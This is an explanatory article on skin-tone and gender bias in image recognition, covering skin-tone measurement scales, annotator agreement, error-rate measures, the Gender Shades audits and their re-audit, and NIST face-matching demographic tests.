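# Skin-tone and gender bias in image recognition and embedding models

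## How image models represent people, and how skin tone, gender and error are measured

Skin-tone and gender bias in image recognition is the tendency of computer vision systems to work less well for people of some skin colours or genders, or to portray them in skewed or stereotyped ways. Researchers have looked for it in software that labels faces as male or female, in the face matchers that phones and border agencies use to check identity, in classifiers of skin disease, and in search and recommendation systems. Most of these systems use a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers.

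"Bias" here refers to two problems. Unequal accuracy means that a model makes more errors on one group than on another. Unequal representation means that a group is rare in a dataset or a set of results, or appears there mostly in stereotyped roles. Either can occur without the other. For example, if an image search for "doctor" returns forty photographs of male doctors, no result is mislabelled, but women are missing.

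### From pixels to an embedding

A model receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional network processes this grid with small filters, often three pixels by three. It slides each filter across the image, multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values beneath them at every position, and adds up the products. The result is a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as a dark edge beside a light one. Later layers apply more filters to these grids, combining edges into textures and textures into parts of objects. A last step averages the final grids into a single list of numbers, the embedding, which is 2,048 long in the widely used network ResNet-50. Training sets the filters' weights by starting from random values, comparing the network's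 output with the right answers for many labelled images, and adjusting every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

To produce an embedding, a vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. Each layer then updates every patch's vector with a mixture of all the other patches' vectors, weighted by how well the vectors match. The vector for a patch of cheek can therefore include information from the wall behind it in the first layer, whereas a small filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

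Training places similar items close together. The usual score of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

One embedding can serve several products. A classifier adds a final layer with one set of weights per label and outputs the label that scores highest. A face matcher compares the embeddings of two photographs and accepts them as the same person if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A search engine embeds the query and returns the nearest images in its catalogue, and a recommender does the same with the item a shopper has just viewed. *Recommendation or Discrimination?* (Khaziev, Casavant and colleagues, 2019) describes a fashion recommender built from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a general collection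 of labelled photographs. The network embedded each clothing picture, and a nearest-neighbour search returned the six closest. This procedure does not separate the garment from the person wearing it, so if the embedding encodes skin tone, the recommendations can depend on the wearer's skin tone as well as the garment. People cannot interpret the individual numbers in an embedding, so reading them will not reveal the problem.

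CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and later models like it can classify images without a fixed list of labels. They learn from pairs of images and captions, using one network to embed the images and another to embed the text as vectors of the same length. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, for example, training computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, then adjusts both networks so that the 1,000 true pairs score high and the 999,000 mismatched ones score low. This places images and text in a shared space. To classify an image, a user writes candidate descriptions ("a photo of a nurse", "a photo of a surgeon"), embeds them, and picks the one nearest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model had no training on those labels. Stereotypes in the captions can affect the result, so researchers use association tests to measure whether one group's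 embeddings lie closer to one set of concepts than to another.

### Skin-tone scales

Showing that a model fails more often on darker skin requires sorting people by skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the most widely used scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders, not to sort people by skin tone. It had four types, all meant for white patients, and a 1988 revision added two more for darker skin. The types now range from I, which always burns and never tans, to VI, which never burns. Doctors assign a type by asking how the patient's skin reacts to the sun.

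Computer vision researchers borrowed the six types and had annotators assign them from photographs. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that a rating made this way is not a Fitzpatrick type. At a biometrics laboratory in Maryland, they asked 345 volunteers the sun-reaction question and measured the lightness of their faces with a colormeter, an instrument that rests on the skin and supplies its own light. Self-reported race, Black or White, accounted for 72% of the variation in measured lightness, while Fitzpatrick type based on the volunteers' answers accounted for only 48%. Sampling only two racial groups with well-separated skin tones makes race a stronger predictor, so the gap would probably be narrower in a more mixed population. Even so, 48% is low for a scale that so many audits treat as a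 measure of skin tone.

The Monk scale, by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk, describes how skin looks. An annotator picks whichever of ten colour swatches is closest to a person's skin. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) describes ten shades as a compromise between the Fitzpatrick scale, which critics find skewed toward lighter skin, and an older 36-shade chart, which requires distinctions that annotators may be unable to make. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales with instrument readings from patients at a New York cancer centre. Patches of skin with the same Monk tone were somewhat more similar in measured colour than patches with the same Fitzpatrick type, though the grouping was weak for both. The paper also criticises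 the lack of a public document explaining how Monk chose or spaced the ten shades.

The individual typology angle, or ITA, replaces the human judge with a formula. Software finds the skin pixels in an image, takes their average or median colour and converts it to CIELAB, a standard colour space with three axes. L* runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, a* from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. Then

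ITA = (180/π) · arctan((L* − 50)/b*)

and a lower angle means darker skin. By the cut-offs in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study of blood-oxygen sensors, skin counts as very light from 55° upwards, light from 41°, intermediate from 28°, tan from 10°, brown from −30°, and dark below that.

For a cheek with L* = 65 and b* = 18, the fraction is 15/18, or 0.83, and the angle is 39.8°, which is in the intermediate band. Photographing the same cheek in half the light, at the same camera exposure, lowers L* to 48.3 and b* to 14.3. The fraction becomes −1.7/14.3, or −0.12, and the angle becomes −6.8°. This changes the person's category from intermediate to brown, skipping the tan band, even though their skin has not changed.

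The formula fails here because a pixel records the light leaving the skin, which depends on both how much light falls on the skin and how much of it the skin reflects. Dark skin under a bright lamp and light skin under a dim one can produce the same pixel. In *True to Tone?*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested ways of copying skin colour from portraits onto digital characters. They note that standard methods often misread dark skin as light skin in shadow. The colour errors in their own tests were consistently larger for darker skin, even though the portraits came from a studio with controlled lighting.

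Measurements from real photographs vary as much as those in the invented example. Khaziev and colleagues measured angles from −33° to 13° in six pictures of a single fashion model, a range that covered three of their six categories. Howard and colleagues compared photographs of each volunteer taken in one room under standard office lighting, but with different cameras and on different days. On average, the lightness of one person's face varied by 38 or 39 units of L*, three times the 13-unit gap between the averages for Black and White volunteers. With a single camera and a grey background to correct against, lightness from photographs correlated with colormeter readings at 0.92, compared with 0.45 for the uncontrolled set.

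Different instruments also give different readings. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's readings were almost perfectly repeatable, and the two ranked people in much the same order, but one gave angles 35.73° lower on average. One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type measured −32°, which indicates dark skin. ITA is therefore much safer for ranking people measured with one device under one protocol than for sorting them into fixed bands. Weir and colleagues chose not to use the bands because the original ones were based only on measurements of people of European ancestry.

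The formula also omits a*, so it ignores redness. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) propose replacing it with two numbers, L* for tone and the hue angle arctan(b*/a*) for the skin's position between red and yellow. They defend measuring skin colour from ordinary photographs because a vision model receives only apparent colour, which includes the effects of lighting. This seems right for testing whether a model fails more often when a face looks dark in the picture, but apparent colour is an unreliable guide to whether it fails more often for dark-skinned people.

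### How far annotators agree

People can allow for lighting in a way that the ITA formula cannot, but they are less consistent. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) turned to automated ratings for exactly this reason: software gives the same image the same score every time. (It will, of course, repeat a wrong score just as faithfully.)

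*Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often annotators agree when using the ten-tone Monk scale. One annotator labelled all 3,564 people in a set of 42,313 photographs, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of those people, 100 for each tone. All three followed a ten-page protocol, with reference faces shown beside the images, and gave one label per person rather than per photograph. They chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one tone 88% of the time, compared with about 10% and 28% for random guessing. Labels of this quality support comparisons between broad groups, such as tones 1 to 3 and tones 8 to 10, but give little support to claims about differences between adjacent tones, such as 6 and 7. The paper also used a classifier to estimate skin tones in the face datasets CelebA and VGGFace2, and found that darker tones were scarce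 in both.

Matias and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the same dataset's labels. It came within one tone about 90% of the time when it received the whole picture, but only 76% when it received the skin alone. The surroundings apparently carry information about the lighting, which people may also use to correct for it.

Untrained annotators do worse at labelling skin tone. For *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) recruited 60 people on a Munich university campus to label photographs from a reference set by Schumann's team. The recruits matched the reference tone in 1,659 of 6,480 labels, about one in four, and were off by 1.46 tones on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was off by an average of 0.93 tones on photographs from the same set.

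Pooling many labels helps a good deal. Schumann and colleagues showed trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana pictures of 19 people whose tones Monk himself had approved, and collected 25 labels per image. The median label fell within one tone of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. But labels differed systematically between regions. In a smaller trial with professional photographers, those in India tended to place one subject at tones 3 to 5, and those in the United States at tones 5 to 7. A team from a single country could therefore shift an entire dataset lighter or darker, even if its members agreed closely with one another. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions, which gives ten labels per image instead of the usual three.

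### Skin tone, race, country of birth and gender

Studies of bias also group people by perceived race or by country of birth, and a result for one grouping does not carry over to another. Skin tone describes appearance and varies widely within any racial group. Race is a social category, and as Khaziev and colleagues point out, nobody can determine from a fashion photograph how the person in it would describe their own race. Annotators instead record perceived race, which they may judge by hair and facial features as much as by skin. Country of birth has the advantage of being an administrative fact that requires no judgement, but it is only loosely tied to appearance. People born in Brazil span nearly the whole range of skin tones, and a child of Nigerian parents born in London counts as British-born.

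Howard and colleagues used a simulation to show that mixing up these variables can produce a false conclusion. They generated artificial face-matching scores that depended on age, gender and colormeter lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the variables that best explained the scores. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness in 97.2% of runs and race in 16.5%. With lightness measured from poorly controlled photographs, it selected race in 99.6% of runs and lightness in 29.2%, because race acted as a proxy for the poorly measured skin tone. So if a study adjusts for skin tone using measurements from web photographs and still finds an effect of race, that effect may still be due to skin tone.

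Gender labels have a similar weakness, because most datasets record perceived gender, which an annotator or a model assigns from appearance as one of two values. Binary labels leave out non-binary people, and they misrecord anyone, transgender or not, whose looks do not fit the annotator's expectations. A classifier that scores 100% against such labels has matched the annotators' guesses, which may differ from how the people pictured would describe themselves. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) gave annotators three choices: more stereotypically male attributes, more stereotypically female attributes, or attributes outside the gender binary. The paper calls the result perceived gender presentation, because no image can settle a person's gender. The third choice makes room for more people, but the label still records an outsider's judgement.

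Self-reported labels avoid guessing from appearance, but they are expensive to collect. Schumann and colleagues also observe that they tend to come with clean, posed images unlike everyday photographs. When testing whether a model treats people who look feminine differently, perceived gender is the relevant variable, provided that researchers report it as perceived gender.

### Measures of error

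An error gap is the difference or the ratio between a model's error rates on two groups. For a classifier, the error rate is the share of images it labels wrongly. A face matcher has two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that it wrongly accepts as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A vendor can lower the false match rate by raising the similarity threshold, but this raises the false non-match rate.

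The harms differ too. A false match can let a stranger into a phone or lead police to the wrong person, while a false non-match shuts out the rightful owner. The two errors can also have different causes. In earlier work that Howard and colleagues review, one study found more false matches among African-American subjects, which skin tone estimated from the images did not explain. Another found more false non-matches, and the better explanation was that some cameras captured darker skin poorly.

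Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. It shows poor performance that an overall average can hide when one group dominates the test set. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 900 people from one group and 70% of 100 people from another. Its overall accuracy is 95.2%, and its worst-group accuracy is 70%. The measure does not show how much better the model does on other groups, and when the worst group is small, a few images can change the result.

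The choice between a difference and a ratio can change the apparent size of a gap completely, as these invented figures show.

| Invented system | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Difference | Ratio | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 points | 10 | 99.0% |
| Occupation classifier | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 70% |

The face matcher makes ten times as many errors for group B, a much worse ratio than the other system's, although the difference looks negligible at fewer than one extra error per hundred comparisons. Over a million comparisons per group, group B would suffer 10,000 errors and the other group 1,000. The difference measures how many extra errors group B bears, and the ratio measures how unevenly the errors fall. Studies of recommendation use a ratio for another purpose, dividing a group's share of the results by its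 share of the catalogue.

Ratios can also mislead. Dividing the face matcher's accuracies instead of its error rates gives 99.9/99.0, or about 1.01, which makes the gap look negligible. And when errors are rare, a ratio depends on very few of them. If the 0.1% came from a single error in 1,000 comparisons, one more error would cut the ratio from 10 to 5. A reported ratio therefore means little without both error rates and the number of comparisons.

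## Audits of systems that label a face as male or female

A gender classifier labels a photographed face as male or female. Companies sell these classifiers inside larger face-analysis services, and developers use them for tasks such as searching photo collections and targeting advertisements. Outsiders can audit a classifier without knowing how it works. They submit photographs of people whose gender labels they already have and count the wrong answers. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial services this way, and researchers still compare new audits with theirs. The project began by accident when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student building an interactive art installation, noticed apparent bias in one program's face tracking, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*.

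### Why existing test sets hid the problem

Buolamwini and Gebru began with two existing collections of test photographs. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, covered 500 public figures and aimed at geographical diversity. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, included 2,194 people whose photographs were clear enough to label. One author assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type by eye, from a single picture. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of those labelled in Adience. IJB-A had 22 darker-skinned women, or 4.4% of the total, so a classifier could have mislabelled all of them and still scored 95.6% overall.

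An official US evaluation of gender classifiers had a similar gap. It used country of origin as a proxy for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out.

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark is a test set built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Government websites publish these portraits under permissive licences, and all six parliaments ranked high for their share of women. The African countries supplied most of the darker-skinned people and the Nordic countries most of the lighter-skinned ones. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

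Three annotators, including the authors, labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The annotators based the gender labels on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. The skin types were judged from photographs, without asking the politicians how their skin reacts to the sun, which is the weakness Howard and colleagues describe. Merging the six types into two groups limits the effect of labelling errors, since a one-step error changes a person's group only between types III and IV.

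### Errors by skin type and gender

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives the percentage of each group that each service mislabelled.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
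| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The effects of skin type and gender were not additive. Face++ was marginally better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones, so testing it on men alone would have shown no problem with darker skin. It labelled about 121 women as male, but only about 5 men as female.

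A single accuracy figure hides most of this. IBM's overall error rate is an average of the four group rates, weighted by each group's share of the benchmark:

0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1

Darker-skinned women account for 7.4 of the 12.1 percentage points in IBM's average error rate, or 61% of the errors. The average also depends on who is in the test set. IJB-A, a government benchmark, consists of 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With those weights, the same four error rates average 5.1%. IBM could therefore have reported almost 95% accuracy on IJB-A while its classifier mislabelled a third of darker-skinned women.

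### How far the design supports the finding

The benchmark's main weakness is that skin type is closely tied to country. Everyone from Senegal and Rwanda counted as darker-skinned, and 96.9% of the Europeans as lighter-skinned. Comparing skin types across the whole set therefore also compares countries, along with differences in cameras, lighting and poses. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses.

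To test whether differences between national photo collections explained the gap in error rates, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent in pose and lighting and who included 91 lighter-skinned people. Error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, close to those for the full set. None of the services mislabelled a lighter-skinned South African woman. Differences between the collections are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the comparison group has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and zero errors among 27 people is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 10%.

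The paper suggests that, even within one country, darker skin could be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Later experiments examined this possibility directly. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the gap from outside but not trace its cause, because the vendors did not disclose their training data and Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label.

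The benchmark also covers only six countries, none of them in Asia. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier studies had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each did better on their own populations, but the benchmark cannot test this without Asian faces from an Asian parliament. Its official portraits are also easy to classify because the lighting is steady and the sitters cooperate. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

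*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, who found that commercial services were consistently less accurate for transgender people and could not classify non-binary people. Better training data could not fix the failure to classify non-binary people, because the services' only labels are male and female.

### The re-audit of 2018

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported running the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested two services the first audit had not covered, Amazon's Rekognition and one from the smaller company Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference between a service's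 highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Service | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.8 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 points |

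Microsoft and Face++ nearly closed the gap on this benchmark, and IBM halved it. All three became more accurate on darker-skinned women, and their overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos performed much like the 2017 services, with no errors on lighter-skinned men and a high error rate on darker-skinned women. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's service labelled 19% of all women as men.

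The contrast suggests that publicly naming the first three companies pushed them to act. This evidence is weak, though, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and both may have improved over the same period. The new versions may also have worked better on these portraits than on faces in general. The researchers had not shared the images with any company, but the 2018 paper described the benchmark in enough detail to rebuild it. IBM tested its new version on a replica.

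### The dispute over confidence thresholds

On that replica, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. Much of the difference may come from which labels each side counted. IBM included only labels with a confidence score above 99%, whereas the auditors accepted whichever label scored higher.

Amazon raised the same issue when it rejected the re-audit. Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud division, complained in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold and had tested an outdated version. Amazon tested the newer version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in gender accuracy between the groups. Wood also argued that labelling a face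 and matching it to an identity are separate functions, built on different technology and training data, so errors in one do not predict errors in the other.

Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply, in which she argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, whatever its function, and that even accurate face recognition can be abused. Amazon advised police to use a 99% confidence threshold, but the Washington County Sheriff's Office had told a reporter, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

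Wood was right that tests of gender labelling do not measure face matching, which needs separate tests. The argument about thresholds is weaker, because Amazon recommended the 99% threshold for police searches that match faces, and the audit concerned gender labels. A threshold also leaves the classifier unchanged and only discards its doubtful answers. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99% threshold would probably have left more darker-skinned women than others without a label, so an audit that applies one should report missing labels as well as wrong ones. Amazon's in-house result is hard to assess because the post gives no error rates and groups people by ethnicity instead of skin tone.

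The companies also came under pressure over how customers used their products. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reported that about 45 researchers had signed an open letter asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reported that IBM had released a database of a million images for studying the diversity of faces. But the pictures came from Flickr users who had no chance to consent to that use. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

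### Whether the gap still stands

The gap has shrunk greatly in some systems but has not disappeared. Its size now depends on the classifier and the photographs. More recent tests are difficult to compare directly with 2018 because they rarely group people by skin tone.

Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, used website portraits of 6,579 professional cricketers. They compared players from Australia, New Zealand, England and South Africa, which they class as the Global North, with players from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, their Global South. Five classifiers each labelled at least 97% of the men correctly in both regions. For women the regions differed sharply:

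| Classifier | Correct, Global North women | Correct, Global South women |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| Amazon | 95.4% | 82.1% |
| Face++ | 89.7% | 61.3% |
| DeepFace (open-source) | 76.0% | 26.3% |
| Libfaceid (open-source) | 30.3% | 15.2% |

Microsoft and Face++ reached near-equality on the parliamentary portraits but not on the cricketers. However, Jaiswal and colleagues grouped the players by country, which is only a rough proxy for skin tone, and picture quality and hairstyles may also differ between the regions. In the same paper, the difference in accuracy between men and women could depend heavily on the choice of photographs. On a set of celebrities, it was under one point for all three commercial services. On a set of Indian faces, it was zero for Microsoft, 3.9 points for Amazon and 19.2 for Face++.

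Jaiswal and colleagues also retrained DeepFace on 16 cricketers, one man and one woman from each country. In a held-out test, its accuracy rose from 30% to 88.75% on Global South women and fell from 100% to 91.25% on Global South men. Part of the original gap therefore seems to have come from a strong tendency to label faces as male, which a few examples could correct.

Some of the gender classifiers that developers can download are still inaccurate. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three gender classifiers, DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace, on computer-generated faces, taking the correct gender and race from the prompt that produced each image. On images made from plain prompts by the newer of two image generators, DeepFace and InsightFace each labelled only 58.5% of Black women correctly. FairFace, whose training data balances seven perceived racial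 groups, labelled at least 95.5% of women of each race correctly. Adding the word "unhappy" to the prompt cut InsightFace's accuracy on Black women to 1%. Some of these errors may come from the image generator, which can produce a face that does not look like the woman the prompt asked for, but FairFace's high scores suggest that most of the plain-prompt faces were recognisably female.

Facial appearance also affects the results of commercial services. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) found Amazon's Rekognition the most reliable of three gender classifiers, but its score fell from 100% for women deemed attractive to 88.96% for those deemed unattractive.

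Multimodal models, which answer written questions about images, can now label a face as male or female without a dedicated classifier. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on two collections of videos made for measuring fairness, with 120 images per group. On the first collection, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly labelled 94.2% of women and 99.2% of men, or 7 errors against 1. On the second, it did slightly better on women. Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 Omni scored between 93.8% and 99.2% for both genders. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 95.4% overall on the first collection but 48.8% on the second, no better than guessing. With samples this small, differences of a few points may be chance.

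Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested models on about 2,000 faces balanced by gender and perceived race. In three standard models, which write an answer one word at a time, accuracy for women and men differed by 1.0 to 3.2 points, and women did not always have the lower accuracy. The gaps varied more in diffusion models, which fill in a whole answer over several passes. When the picture showed little beyond the face, one of them, MMaDA, labelled 68.5% of women and 91.9% of men correctly, while two others were more accurate for women by 10 and 13 points. MMaDA's gap disappeared when the picture included more of the surroundings.

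The accuracy gap between women and men is thus much smaller in the standard multimodal models than in the services of 2017. But both papers report gender accuracy for all women together, which can hide a higher error rate for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for all women in 2017 was 10.7%, about half its rate for darker-skinned women. The multimodal results therefore cannot show whether the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru found for darker-skinned women has closed.

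## Government tests of face matching

Labelling a face as male or female and matching it to an identity are separate tasks, as Amazon insisted when it disputed the 2018 re-audit. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise objected in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people were citing *Gender Shades* against face recognition, although that study had not tested it. They measured the corresponding gaps in matching. The rate at which algorithms mistook two strangers for the same person varied greatly between groups, while the rate at which they failed to match two photos of the same person varied much less.

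NIST groups people by country of birth or, for police photographs, by race. It has no record of their skin tone, so it cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of facial structure, cameras or anything else that varies between countries.

### How one threshold gives groups different error rates

The network that produces a face matcher's embeddings has usually been trained without photographs of either person being compared. How far apart it places two different people therefore depends on how well it learned, from photographs of others, to distinguish faces like theirs.

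Suppose, as an invented example, that similarity scores between strangers in group A follow a bell curve with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.50 is four standard deviations above the average, and about 0.003% of pairs reach it. In group B the embeddings lie a little closer together, so strangers average 0.20, with the same standard deviation. The threshold is now three standard deviations above the average and 0.135% of pairs reach it, so a 0.10 increase in the average has multiplied the false match rate by 43.

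The two groups may have the same false non-match rate. If pairs of photographs of the same person score 0.80 on average in both groups, again with the same spread, 0.135% of those pairs fall below the threshold in each group. Raising the threshold to 0.60 for group B alone would equalise the false matches, but the matcher would then reject 2.3% of that group's genuine pairs, 17 times as many as before. It would also have to identify who belongs to group B. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, explains that a system uses one fixed threshold because it usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph.

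Many academic studies compare false non-match rates after fixing the false match rate at the same level for every group, which means setting a separate threshold for each group. Grother and colleagues point out that this hides differences in false matches between groups, and that a useful report gives both error rates for each group at the threshold the system actually uses.

### The 2019 NIST report

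NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers, mostly companies, on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government files: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. The first three kinds mostly meet official standards for image quality, but border photographs do not, because officers have little time and cannot control the surroundings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the rest NIST used country of birth and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for race.

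False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also high for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men across algorithms and datasets, though sex had a smaller effect than race. Children and the elderly also had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

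False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and which group had the highest rate depended on the algorithm and the photographs.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is good evidence that East Asian faces are not inherently harder to tell apart, and it suggests that training data matters. The results do not prove that training data matters, since developers do not disclose their data, but researchers have tested the idea directly by retraining matchers on balanced data.

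The industry was quick to question the comparisons between countries. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites Somalia, where one of the most accurate algorithms had a false match rate of about 1%. The rate was 0.07% for neighbouring Ethiopia, whose ethnic majority is closely related. A fourteenfold difference between such similar populations probably reflects errors in the records. For example, if one person's photograph appears under two names, a correct match counts as a false one. Such errors could inflate the rates for some countries, but they would not readily explain why women have more false matches than men in every dataset.

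### A leading algorithm in NIST's running table

NIST continues to test new algorithms as developers submit them, and publishes a running table of differences between groups in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on 5 March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. It then compares high-quality portraits of two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups. The test is demanding because strangers who share all three characteristics are easier to confuse than a random pair.

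The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gives these figures for the algorithm that performed best overall in March 2025:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Lowest false match rate (Eastern European men aged 35–50) | about 1 in 15,000 |
| Highest false match rate (West African women over 65) | about 1 in 50 |
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 358 |
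| West African rate divided by Eastern European rate | 17.42 |

The last two figures are for the same algorithm. The 17.42 is an average over both sexes and all ages, so it isolates region of birth. (NIST names East Africa in its notes on this column.) The 358 compares the two most extreme groups, which differ in region, sex and age. If the effect of region is about the same for everyone, dividing 358 by 17.42 leaves a factor of about 21 for sex and age together.

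The other leading algorithms had similar gaps. Among the ten best, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Multiplying the three averages gives about 307, so a few moderate effects can together produce a ratio in the hundreds.

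Even the lowest rate in the row is about twice the overall rate of one in 33,000. The overall rate presumably comes from a broader mix of pairs, including people of different sexes, ages and regions, whom an algorithm can easily tell apart. A buyer who sees only the overall rate would therefore underestimate the risk for all 50 groups.

NIST has few photographs of some groups, such as West African women over 65, so their rates are uncertain, and the ratio of two such rates is even more uncertain. The regional ratio is steadier because it pools ten groups. The Federation of American Scientists also quotes Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, as saying that in practice the company finds a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. That is far below NIST's figures, but it comes from a private conversation, without the data needed to compare the two.

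Better accuracy has not reliably reduced the ratios between demographic groups' false match rates. The best algorithms' false non-match rate in NIST's tests of good frontal photographs fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their false match ratios for region, sex and age over successive versions, while SenseTime's rose and four other companies had mixed results. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, though some developers have made little progress in reducing them.

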